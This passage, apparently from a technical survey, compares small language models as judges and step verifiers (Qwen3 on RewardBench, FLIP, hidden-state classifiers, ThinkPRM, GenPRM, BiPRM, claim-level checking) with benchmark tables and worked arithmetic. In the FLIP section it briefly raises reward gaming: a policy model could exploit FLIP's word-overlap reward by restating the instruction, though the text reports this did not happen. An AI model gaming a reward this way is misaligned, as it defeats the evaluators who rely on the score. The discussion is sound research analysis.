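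A judge could do well on the mathematics pairs by choosing the shorter text. According to *AceMath* (2024), the correct, human-written solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed than GPT-4's faulty ones, which may partly explain why scores have risen above 95%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) repeats a related warning that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps.

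RewardMATH, a harder replacement, compares one correct solution in GPT-4's wording with nine wrong ones, and most reward models score about 30% or less on it. Style explains only part of that drop, since beating nine wrong solutions is much harder than beating one. If the comparisons were independent, a judge with an 87.5% chance of winning each one would win all nine only 30% of the time.

### Qwen3 judges with thinking mode off and on

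In 2025, Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench. They showed the models every pair of answers twice, once with the better answer first and once with it second, and counted both verdicts, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%. The usual procedure shows each pair once in a random order, so the same judge could score above or below 50% by chance.

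| Judge | Thinking mode | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Off | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | On | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Off | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | On | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | On | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

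Thinking mode, which lets the model reason at length before its verdict, added about 20 points on the Reasoning section at every model size. With the mode off, output took up almost a quarter of the two larger models' computation, so the judges apparently still wrote a short explanation. The comparison is therefore between brief and long reasoning.

The style of the mathematics solutions can't explain all of these scores. If every pair counts equally, a 4-billion-parameter judge that got all 447 mathematics pairs right from style alone would still have needed to judge 94% of the code pairs correctly to reach its score. The 1.7-billion judge would have needed 81%. The 0.6-billion judge would have needed only 57%, so most of its improvement over chance could in principle come from the style of the mathematics solutions.

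These results are much better than JudgeBoard's for models of the same sizes, but JudgeBoard's two smallest Qwen3 judges worked without thinking mode and without a correct solution to compare with the wrong one.

The smallest judge failed on Chat Hard and Safety in both modes. Jayarao and colleagues describe it as worse than random there, but unreadable verdicts probably explain the shortfall. In thinking mode, 7.0% of its Chat Hard verdicts and 4.3% of its Safety verdicts didn't follow the required format. If these were counted as errors, the judge was right on almost exactly half of the readable ones, the same as random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard on Safety, where a judge that always preferred the refusal would score 66%. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored only a little higher, at 72%.

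### Examples, rubrics and reference answers

Jayarao and colleagues also tried ways to help the judges when thinking mode was off. The next table gives accuracy on the Reasoning section. The last column gives the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's computation as a multiple of what it uses without help.

| Help for the judge | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 65.8% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
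| Seven worked examples | 51.0% | 66.1% | 79.2% | 8.7 |
| Rubric (a list of criteria) | 51.7% | 63.4% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 50.1% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 1.6 |
| Three verdicts combined | 52.1% | 65.7% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Thinking mode | 70.3% | 86.9% | 96.1% | 2.9 |

The seven examples cost the most and barely improved the small judges' scores. Reference answers cost less and raised the scores of the two larger judges by almost 9 points each, but they did not help the smallest judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these references, so they could be wrong, unlike the answer keys in SLMJury. The cost column does not include the cost of writing them.

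Rubrics worked best on Safety, where they raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge to 84.5% and the 4-billion one to 95.3%, well above their scores in thinking mode. But each part of the benchmark had its own rubric, and the one for dangerous requests includes the fact that refusing is correct, which gives the judge the kind of answer to prefer. The 0.6-billion judge couldn't use this hint, and its Safety score fell to 44.0%.

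According to Jayarao and colleagues, thinking mode uses less than twice as much computation as the plain prompt. That is true of the two larger judges on average over the four sections, but on Reasoning thinking mode used 4.3, 2.9 and 2.5 times as much, from the smallest judge to the largest. The delay grows more than the computation because a model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time. The computation for writing alone rose 34-fold, 9-fold and 7-fold.

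### Order and length

The order and length of the answers can also sway a judge that has to choose between them. The main bias table in the Qwen3 study covers only the 4-billion-parameter model, so it provides little evidence about small judges. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, that model kept its verdict after the answers swapped places 83% of the time with thinking mode off and 91% with it on. On the Reasoning section, the figures were 76% and 96%. With thinking mode off, the model's accuracy on that section was 77%, which implies that it was right in both orders for about 65% of pairs, wrong in both for about 11%, and changed its verdict for the remaining 24%.

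To measure length bias, Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse answer with extra text. The judge's average consistency was 74% with thinking mode off and 83% with it on, the lowest figures for any bias in the study.

Evidence on smaller judges is scarce. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested Mistral's 3-billion-parameter Ministral model on pairs of texts from two collections that people had already rated. The model kept its verdict in 78% to 79% of pairs when the order of the texts was swapped. This figure was above 90% when the human ratings were far apart, but fell to 70% on one collection and 65% on the other when they were close. When the verdict did change, the model favoured the first text 89% of the time on one collection and 2% of the time on the other. A fixed correction for favouring the first answer would therefore make some results worse, so showing the model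 both orders is safer.

Larger judges usually depend less on the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen3-8B, the most biased judge, by 19. Reasoning models were less biased than cheap models but still had some bias.

The preference for longer responses may be less serious than it looks, because people share it. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), twelve judges, including the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, chose the longer response 64.9% of the time on average, while people chose it 60.2% of the time on the same comparisons.

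### FLIP: guessing the question from the answer

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIP, a method for scoring answers without asking the small model to judge them. The model sees only the answer and guesses the instruction behind it. A program then scores the answer by how many words the guess shares with the real instruction. The guess should be close to the real instruction if the answer is good, and further from it if the answer strays off topic.

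Let $|x|$ be the number of words in the real instruction, $|x'|$ the number in the guess and $m$ the number they share, counting repeats. The score is the F1 of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$P = \frac{m}{|x'|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|x|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{|x| + |x'|}$$

The program ignores capital letters, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

In one example from the paper, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. This instruction has 13 words after tidying. The model was given the right answer, which follows the emoji rule, and guessed a 14-word request to explain the term's meaning and development and to include an emoji that represents politics. The two instructions share five words, so the score is (2 × 5)/(13 + 14) = 10/27, or 0.37.

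The wrong answer has a single emoji at the end, and the model's guess was "Define politics, including its origins and main topics of study." Only "politics" and "of" match, so the score is 4/23, or 0.17. FLIP picks the right answer, although the model never inferred that every sentence had to end with an emoji.

Counting words is a crude way to compare the two instructions, but it worked better than the alternatives. With four Qwen3 models making the guesses, average accuracy was 37.4%. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rated their similarity instead, accuracy was 31.8%.

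### Four candidates instead of two

Those accuracies come from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. The model must pick the one right answer from four, so guessing earns 25%. Most of the prompts come from real users' unpublished conversations with AI models. Wang and colleagues used four of the benchmark's six parts. In Focus, the three wrong answers respond to slightly altered versions of the prompt, so they are off topic. In Factuality, the wrong answers contain factual errors. Precise IF adds a rule to each prompt, such as avoiding the letter u. Math has 183 problems, from middle-school physics to college calculus.

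Wang and colleagues compared FLIP with three kinds of direct judging: rating each answer from 1 to 10, picking the best from a list of all four, and comparing the answers in pairs. They tested 13 models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, seven of which count as small here. The table shows averages over all 13.

| Part | Rating | List | Pairs | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 19.5% | 27.3% | 24.2% | 59.6% |
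| Factuality | 16.4% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Precise IF | 12.2% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 23.3% |
| Math | 21.2% | 19.1% | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Average | 17.3% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 34.5% |

The paper's main claim is that FLIP outperforms direct judging by 79.6%, the average of three relative gains (99.4%, 64.3% and 75.1%). All three baselines score below chance. In absolute terms, FLIP scores 15 points higher on average.

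Direct judging can fall below chance because unreadable outputs and ties for the top score count as errors. All the methods had a limit of 512 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons before it decides. The Qwen3 models produced a usable choice from the list only 43.5% of the time, and Qwen3-4B scored 3.2% on Math with this method. When Jayarao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B thinking mode and a 32,000-token context, it chose correctly in 96% of the Reasoning pairs. The token limit probably explains much of the difference, although choosing among four answers is also harder than choosing between two.

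When Wang and colleagues count only usable outputs, FLIP averages 40.2% accuracy, against 34.3% for the list, 32.9% for pairs and 26.6% for ratings, and its average relative gain falls from 79.6% to about 30%. For the Qwen3 family, FLIP and the list both score about 50%. The methods had different shares of usable outputs, so these averages cover somewhat different problems. Wang and colleagues reasonably argue that an unusable verdict is a failure for anyone who depends on the judge, but this doesn't show that small models judge this badly when they have more room to write.

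### Off-topic answers and faulty reasoning

Most of FLIP's advantage comes from Focus. On the other three parts it averages 26.1%, about a point above guessing, and on Math it scores only 27.2%. If only usable outputs count, its Math score is 39.8%, which is better than guessing but only slightly above the 37% to 38% that direct judging scores on the same measure.

The weakness in mathematics follows from the method. Two solutions to the GSM8K soda problem, one ending in 14 and one in 13, describe the same party and the same three 12-packs. A model would guess nearly the same question from either, so the faulty count would hardly affect the score. In the mathematical example that Wang and colleagues print, the solutions differ in the form of the answer. Both arrive at the same number of protons, but only the right one states it in billions, as the question asks.

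Larger models don't score higher on Math with FLIP. Six models with 12 to 32 billion parameters averaged 26.3%, slightly less than the 13 smaller ones. Direct judging does improve with size. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 59.2% by comparing pairs but 25.7% with FLIP.

Training makes a large difference even for the smallest models. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of reward models trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. Its version of Qwen3-0.6B scores 71.6% on Math, while the ordinary Qwen3-0.6B with FLIP scores 26.3%. Malik and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model averages 74.7% over all six parts of RewardBench 2, close to the 76.5% of the far larger Claude Opus 4. Wang and colleagues recommend a trained reward model wherever a suitable one exists, and offer FLIP for cases where nobody has collected comparisons to train on.

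FLIP is somewhat useful even without that training. In a best-of-N test, an 8-billion-parameter solver wrote 16 answers to each of 300 prompts per benchmark, and five judges chose among them. FLIP raised accuracy from 54.0% to 62.5% on the instruction-following test IFEval, and from 23.7% to 27.1% on MATH. The gain on MATH is about ten problems, and it may come from discarding answers that strayed from the problem.

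Wang and colleagues also used Qwen3-1.7B as the judge supplying rewards for reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The OLMo model's average score over five benchmarks rose from 62.3% to 64.6% with FLIP and to 63.5% with direct ratings. The judge had a 25,000-token context in this experiment.

A model trained on FLIP's rewards could exploit them by restating the instruction in its answer. This didn't happen in the experiment, where the share of responses that copied the whole prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3%.

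### Reading a judgement from hidden states

Li and colleagues also do without a written verdict in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, the January 2026 paper mentioned earlier. They call their approach Representation-as-a-Judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered problems from GSM8K, MATH and GPQA. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logicality, which is whether each step follows valid rules.

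Next, Li and colleagues gave the same evaluation prompts to smaller models, which they left unchanged, and recorded the models' hidden states at every layer. In the typical version, they averaged these states over all the tokens, compressed the result to 50 numbers and trained a simple classifier on those numbers to predict whether DeepSeek-V3 had given a high rating (4 or 5) or a low one.

The table gives F1 scores for logicality, first when the model wrote a rating and then when the classifier used the model's hidden states. Each score is an average of the F1 scores for the high and low groups, weighted by group size. The examples are evenly spread over the five ratings, so 60% are low, and a judge that always answered "low" would score 45.

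| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57.2, 68.4 | 52.0, 78.8 | 49.9, 71.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.1, 65.0 | 45.5, 78.8 | 74.4, 80.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.5, 72.8 | 51.3, 83.7 | 63.3, 74.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2, 68.4 | 64.8, 79.8 | 58.8, 80.7 |

The written ratings were often little better than giving the same answer every time, and the classifiers always did better. The 8-billion-parameter model had no clear advantage when a classifier used its internal states. Predicting the exact rating was harder. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, the classifier scored 59 and the written rating scored 15.

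Li and colleagues conclude that evaluating takes less capacity than generating. Wang and colleagues explain FLIP with almost the opposite idea, that small models generate better than they judge. Both can be true if small models mainly have trouble putting a judgement into words. The Qwen3 results on RewardBench suggest that long reasoning can partly overcome this trouble.

The classifiers learned to reproduce DeepSeek-V3's ratings, however, and nobody checked those ratings against the correct answers. If DeepSeek-V3 missed a faulty step, a classifier that also missed it would be scored as right. The test sets are also very small. A balanced set needs the same number of examples for each rating, so the rarest rating limits its size. For logicality on GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 gave only 26 answers a 4, which left 130 examples in all, 26 of them for testing. The MATH figures are more reliable because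 they come from 98 test examples.

The classifiers also transferred poorly between datasets. With Qwen3-1.7B, a classifier trained on GSM8K scored 62.9 for logicality on MATH, and one trained on MATH scored 27.2 on GSM8K, well below what always giving the same answer would score. These scores are 21 and 46 points lower than those within a single dataset, although Li and colleagues call the high-or-low results comparable.

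The method may still save money within one dataset. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B's classifiers to select solutions for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. This worked about as well as selecting by DeepSeek-V3's own ratings and better than selecting at random. A user who moves to a new kind of problem would probably have to pay for new ratings from the large judge first.

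## ThinkPRM and claim-level checking: small models that verify reasoning steps

The hidden-state classifiers were trained on a large model's ratings, which nobody had checked. Step verifiers can be trained on better labels, because people have marked individual steps in many thousands of solutions as right or wrong. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples that agreed with such labels, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from almost useless to fairly good at recognising flawed olympiad solutions. Carefully selecting training data seems to help small judges much as it helped small solvers, though none of these judges is reliable enough to certify a solution alone.

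### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and OmniMATH. The judge gets the problem and the numbered steps, without a reference, and has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct.

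One of the problems asks for a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 such that $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. Step 0 of the solution uses the fact that the cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 subtracts 360° to get 208°. Step 2 then wrongly uses $\cos\theta = \cos(180° - \theta)$, although the two sides have opposite signs. The correct output is 2, and a judge that marks the solution wrong but places the error in step 3 gets no credit.

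Zheng and colleagues had up to five annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics label each solution, and dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. The remaining cases are probably clearer than those a judge would see in practice.

The annotators also found flaws in 3.5% of the solutions with the right final answer for GSM8K, 19% for MATH, 32% for OlympiadBench and 52% for OmniMATH. A judge that only compares final answers, as in SLMJury, would pass all of these flawed solutions.

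If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the right step, and $b$ is the share of flawless solutions that it clears, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Suppose a judge finds the first error in 40 of 100 flawed solutions and clears 90 of 100 flawless ones. Its F1 is (2 × 0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 + 0.9) = 0.55, or 55 on the scale that papers use, while the plain average would be 65. A judge that accepts everything scores zero. (The F1 scores for FLIP and CompassVerifier combine different quantities, so they aren't comparable with these.)

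### Human labels and automatic ones

Marking steps by hand is expensive, so many step verifiers have learned from automatic labels instead. In a common method, a second model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as right if any completion reaches the correct answer. These labels are noisy because a model can recover from a bad step or reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and on a hard problem it may fail to reach the answer even from a sound step.

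Better labels helped much more on olympiad problems than on school arithmetic, judging by the ProcessBench scores that *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports for two 7-billion-parameter judges built on Qwen2.5-Math. The judge trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 68.2 on GSM8K, which covers school arithmetic, and 44.3 on OmniMATH, which covers olympiad problems. The judge trained on 445,000 automatically labelled examples scored 62.5 and 7.7. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low F1 for a judge trained on automatic labels.

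### ThinkPRM

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer labels because they started from models that already reasoned at length. The smallest was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which they taught to write a review of each step before giving a verdict.

The training solutions came from PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions to MATH problems whose steps were labelled by people. QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, reviewed these solutions step by step. Khalifa and colleagues kept a review only if it gave every step a readable label that matched the human one and stayed within 4,096 tokens. They stopped once they had kept 1,000 reviews, about half of them of correct solutions. These reviews cover about 8,100 step labels, around 1% of PRM800K. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter model took half an hour on four workstation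 graphics cards.

The filter lets the student learn from a mediocre teacher only where the teacher was right. Khalifa and colleagues compared it with a looser filter, which kept a review if its last verdict matched whether the solution's final answer was correct. The strict filter yielded 65,000 reviews from the whole of PRM800K, and the looser one yielded 128,000. In guided search, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge did substantially worse when trained on the larger set.

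The next table shows scores on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench before and after fine-tuning on the 1,000 reviews. Brackets show the share of outputs without a usable verdict.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | OlympiadBench, before | OlympiadBench, after | OmniMATH, before | OmniMATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5) | 5.0 (51%) | 76.3 (1%) | 5.4 (55%) | 75.7 (2%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (7) | 44.8 (18%) | 73.4 (1%) | 45.7 (21%) | 74.0 (1%) |
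| R1-Distill-Qwen (14) | 72.8 (13%) | 87.3 (2%) | 67.8 (19%) | 85.7 (2%) |
| QwQ-Preview (32) | 50.6 (8%) | 73.1 (15%) | 55.5 (11%) | 73.2 (8%) |

The smallest model gained about 70 points. It finished 10 to 11 points behind the 14-billion-parameter version but slightly ahead of the 7-billion version and its own teacher, QwQ. This ranking is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two largest models received a lighter kind of fine-tuning that adjusts only small added matrices, and QwQ still often failed to give a verdict.

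These scores differ from the standard ProcessBench F1 because Khalifa and colleagues scored a single yes or no on the whole solution, so the judge didn't have to locate the error. They put random guessing at 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on OmniMATH, whereas a coin-flipping judge would score 50 on a harmonic mean of two accuracies. Their baselines roughly fit the kind of F1 reported for CompassVerifier. If the scores are that kind of F1 and its two components are about equal, roughly three quarters of the OmniMATH solutions that ThinkPRM-1.5B accepts are flawless, compared with 24% of all the solutions there. That would be a big improvement, but the remaining quarter would still contain errors.

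### How much came from finishing the review

Before fine-tuning, more than half of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs contained no usable verdict. Khalifa and colleagues saw judges that hadn't been fine-tuned solve the problem themselves instead of reviewing the solution, repeat themselves endlessly, or keep reasoning until they ran out of tokens. Some of the 70-point gain must come from fixing these failures, but they don't report how much.

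Counting invalid outputs as rejections gives a rough estimate of how much readable outputs contributed to the gain. If fine-tuning had made every output readable without improving the verdicts, the OlympiadBench score would have about doubled, from 5 to 10. If it had improved the verdicts to their final quality but left half the outputs invalid, the score would have risen to about 50. Readable outputs add about 5 points with the old verdicts and about 26 with the new ones, so most of the gain depended on better judgement.

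A score of 5 also means that the untrained model accepted fewer than one in ten of the correct solutions. JudgeBoard's untrained small judges, by contrast, accepted nearly everything. The prompt may be partly responsible, since Khalifa and colleagues found that different instructions could change a judge's score considerably. QwQ scored 50.6 on OlympiadBench when asked for a single verdict, 65.4 when asked for the first wrong step, and 40.1 when asked for a decision on every step.

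### Small judges on the standard score

GenPRM-1.5B starts from the same distilled model as ThinkPRM-1.5B but has a score on the standard measure. Zhao and colleagues trained it without human step labels, using a stricter version of the automatic method. They counted a step as correct only if completions that start after it reach the right answer at least 80% as often as completions that start before it. If the success rate falls from 60% to 30%, the ratio is 0.5 and the step counts as wrong, even though some completions still succeed.

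QwQ-32B then reviewed each step in words and with a short program, whose output it could use before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues kept a solution only if these verdicts agreed with the automatic labels on every step. This filter removed about 51% of the data and left about 23,000 examples. The finished judge also writes and runs programs when it checks a step.

BiPRM is a different kind of judge that scores steps directly, without writing anything. A verifier of this kind normally reads from left to right, so it scores an early step before seeing where the step leads. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, added a second pass that reads the steps in reverse order. For step $t$, the final score mixes the two:

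$$r_t = \sigma_t\, r_t^{\text{forward}} + (1-\sigma_t)\, r_t^{\text{backward}}$$

A small network sets the weight $\sigma_t$ separately for each step. The training data were about 400,000 solutions with automatic labels.

The table gives first-error F1 for judges with 1.5 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Skywork-PRM is a step verifier with undisclosed training data.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | OmniMATH |
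|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading only | 37.8 | 37.7 | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| BiPRM | 46.8 | 37.9 | 32.9 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-PRM | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| GenPRM, one review | 52.8 | 66.6 | 55.1 | 54.5 |
| GenPRM, eight reviews | 51.3 | 74.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |

Reading backwards helped a lot on OlympiadBench but hardly at all on MATH. BiPRM's score still falls from 46.8 on GSM8K to 28.0 on OmniMATH. Skywork-PRM's score drops further, though its GSM8K score is somewhat inflated because Zheng and colleagues set its cutoff between right and wrong steps to maximise that score.

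GenPRM is much better on hard problems. It averages 57.3 over the four parts with one review and 63.4 with eight, just above GPT-4o's 61.9. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Written reviews explain part of GenPRM's advantage over the other small judges. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the same data to answer only yes or no, and it averaged 60.0, compared with 75.2 for the version that wrote reviews. They don't report this comparison at 1.5 billion parameters. GenPRM's weak result on GSM8K, the easiest part, is unexplained, though its training problems all came from MATH.

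Extra reviews don't always help, and on GSM8K they slightly lowered the score. Voting makes the verdict a judge gives most often more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter judge was wrong more often than not on about a fifth of its decisions, and adding votes on those decisions made the result wrong more often. GenPRM averages probabilities instead of counting votes, but this should have roughly the same effect.

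### Proofs by frontier models

ProcessBench's solutions come from models released in 2024 or earlier. *Hard2Verify* uses 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems require a proof instead of a short answer. Experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake or lacked justification.

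On the Hard2Verify benchmark, Skywork-PRM-1.5B scored 7.5 on finding the first error, and even a 72-billion-parameter Qwen step verifier scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. *Hard2Verify* attributes such failures to leniency, since the weaker prompted general models marked almost every step as correct. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify.

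The small step verifier seems to have made the opposite error, rejecting too many solutions. Its published scores imply that it rejected about 93% of the flawed solutions but also about 88% of the flawless ones. It identified the first wrong step in only about 5% of the flawed solutions.

The benchmark includes neither ThinkPRM nor GenPRM, so it doesn't show how well a small judge that writes reviews would do. An experiment with the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss suggests that longer thinking would help more than repeated checks. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its step-level score from 59.7 to 70.9, while a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort reviews brought no meaningful gain.

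### Guided search with a small solver

A step verifier can also help while the solver is still working. In guided search, the solver proposes several next steps, the verifier scores each resulting partial solution, and only the best ones continue. Khalifa and colleagues sampled four next steps for each surviving partial solution, for at most 20 rounds, and took the most common final answer. ThinkPRM writes a review of each partial solution, and the score is the probability it then gives to "yes" relative to "no".

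Llama-3.2-3B generated solutions to 100 problems from MATH-500. ThinkPRM-1.5B beat a classifier built on the same base model by about 5 percentage points, although the classifier was trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. With 16 partial solutions under consideration, it also beat an 8-billion-parameter step verifier by more than 7 points. Averaging four reviews of each partial solution added over 5 points.

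A system with fewer than five billion parameters in total thus improved its answers without help from a large model. But a five-point difference here is only five problems, so chance could explain much of the difference in any one comparison. The method also takes a lot of computation. Scoring 16 partial solutions in each of ten rounds takes 160 reviews, or about 160,000 tokens if each review is as long as the training examples, whereas the classifier would score them without generating any text.

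BiPRM can't run its backward pass in this setting because the later steps don't exist yet. *GPRM* (2026), which presents another judge that uses later steps, notes that the solver would first have to extend each candidate step into a complete solution.

### How VibeThinker-3B checks itself

Xu and colleagues have VibeThinker-3B judge its own solutions, a method they call Claim-Level Reliability Assessment. The model attempts a problem 32 times, extracts five claims from each attempt that were important to its decisions, and tries to confirm or refute each one. Checking five short claims takes far fewer tokens than rereading a solution that may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

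If the model upholds $c$ of an attempt's five claims, the attempt gets the weight

$$r = \left(\frac{c}{5}\right)^5$$

An attempt with all five claims upheld has a weight of 1. One failed claim lowers the weight to 0.33, two lower it to 0.08 and three to 0.01. The program groups attempts that reach the same answer, adds up their weights and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose 20 attempts agree on one answer but each has one failed claim, while 12 agree on another and have no failed claims. The first group totals 6.6 and the second 12, so the program picks the minority answer.

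| Test | Average single try | With claim checking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.4% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3% | 95.4% |
| BruMO 2025 | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2% | 72.9% |

HMMT and BruMO are university-run contests for school students. Each result with claim checking is an average over eight repetitions of the whole procedure.

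The comparison doesn't show that checking the claims helped, because the procedure combines 32 attempts, and taking their most common answer would also beat a single try. Xu and colleagues report no result for this majority vote. If the model upheld every claim, all the weights would be 1 and the procedure would be a majority vote, so a judge that detected no errors would still appear to produce a gain.

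Plain voting could account for nearly all of the improvement on AIME 2026. A model that always solves 27 of the 30 problems, solves two others 65% of the time and never solves the last would average 28.3 problems, or 94.3%, on a single try. With 32 attempts, the right answer would usually win the vote on the two uncertain problems, raising the score to about 29 out of 30, or 96.7%. VibeThinker-3B's 97.1% is 233 correct answers out of 240, one more than it would get by solving 29 problems in each of eight repetitions. Nobody outside Weibo knows which problems it solved how often, so this example shows only that voting is a sufficient explanation.

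The gain on IMO-AnswerBench is about 17 of 400 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the same baseline is missing. Xu and colleagues also don't report how often the model's verdicts on claims were right. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions, which gives some reason to doubt those verdicts.

The baseline matters because a judge that selects worse answers than a majority vote can still improve the vote. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes two verifiers of reasoning steps that lost to a plain majority vote when they picked the highest-scoring solution, but beat it when their scores served as weights in the vote. Claim checking may well improve the vote in the same way. Rerunning the vote with equal weights on the same 32 attempts would show whether it does, and would take almost no computation.

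### Choosing and certifying

A weak judge can help choose among many attempts because a small average difference between the weights it gives right and wrong attempts can be enough. Suppose the judge always upholds true claims but catches a false one only a fifth of the time, and that every wrong attempt contains one false claim. A right attempt then has a weight of 1. A wrong attempt has a weight of 0.33 if its false claim is caught and 1 if it isn't, for an average of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.87. If 15 attempts reach the right answer and 17 agree on the same wrong one, a majority vote picks the wrong answer. With weighting, the right answer totals 15 and the wrong one averages 14.7, and the right answer wins about 69% of the time.

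The same judge is no use for certifying a single solution. If it upholds all five claims of one attempt from this group, the chance that the attempt is right is 52%, hardly better than the 47% without the judge. The errors it occasionally catches add up over 32 attempts, but a person with one solution gets only one verdict.

The example assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If all 17 wrong attempts share one false claim that the judge always accepts, their weights stay at 1 and the wrong answer wins. This is most likely when the judge is a copy of the solver, because both may make the same error.

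BiPRM's results show that the two abilities are only loosely connected. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with different loss functions, the formulas that penalise its errors during training. One treats each step as a right-or-wrong classification, and the other penalises the squared distance between the score and the label. The best-of-N figures are averages over three larger solvers and several values of N, the number of attempts, from 8 to 128.

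| Version of BiPRM | Best-of-N accuracy, MATH-500 | First-error F1, MATH | First-error F1, OmniMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 40.3% | 37.9 | 28.0 |
| Squared-error loss | 40.5% | 23.5 | 7.1 |

The two versions chose equally well, but the second was much worse at finding errors, which a best-of-N test alone would not show. *SAPO* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it compared judges on solutions from half-billion-parameter Qwen models. The judges' accuracy on step labels improved steadily, but their best-of-N results did not. Because of this mismatch, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting step-level scores alongside final-answer accuracy.

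A judge can't select a right answer that the solver never produced, and it often misses one that the solver did produce. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* that the accuracy of selection with separately trained judges remains well below the share of problems that the solver gets right at least once. When every attempt is wrong, best-of-N and weighted voting still return an answer, and only a judge that can certify whether an answer is correct could warn the user.
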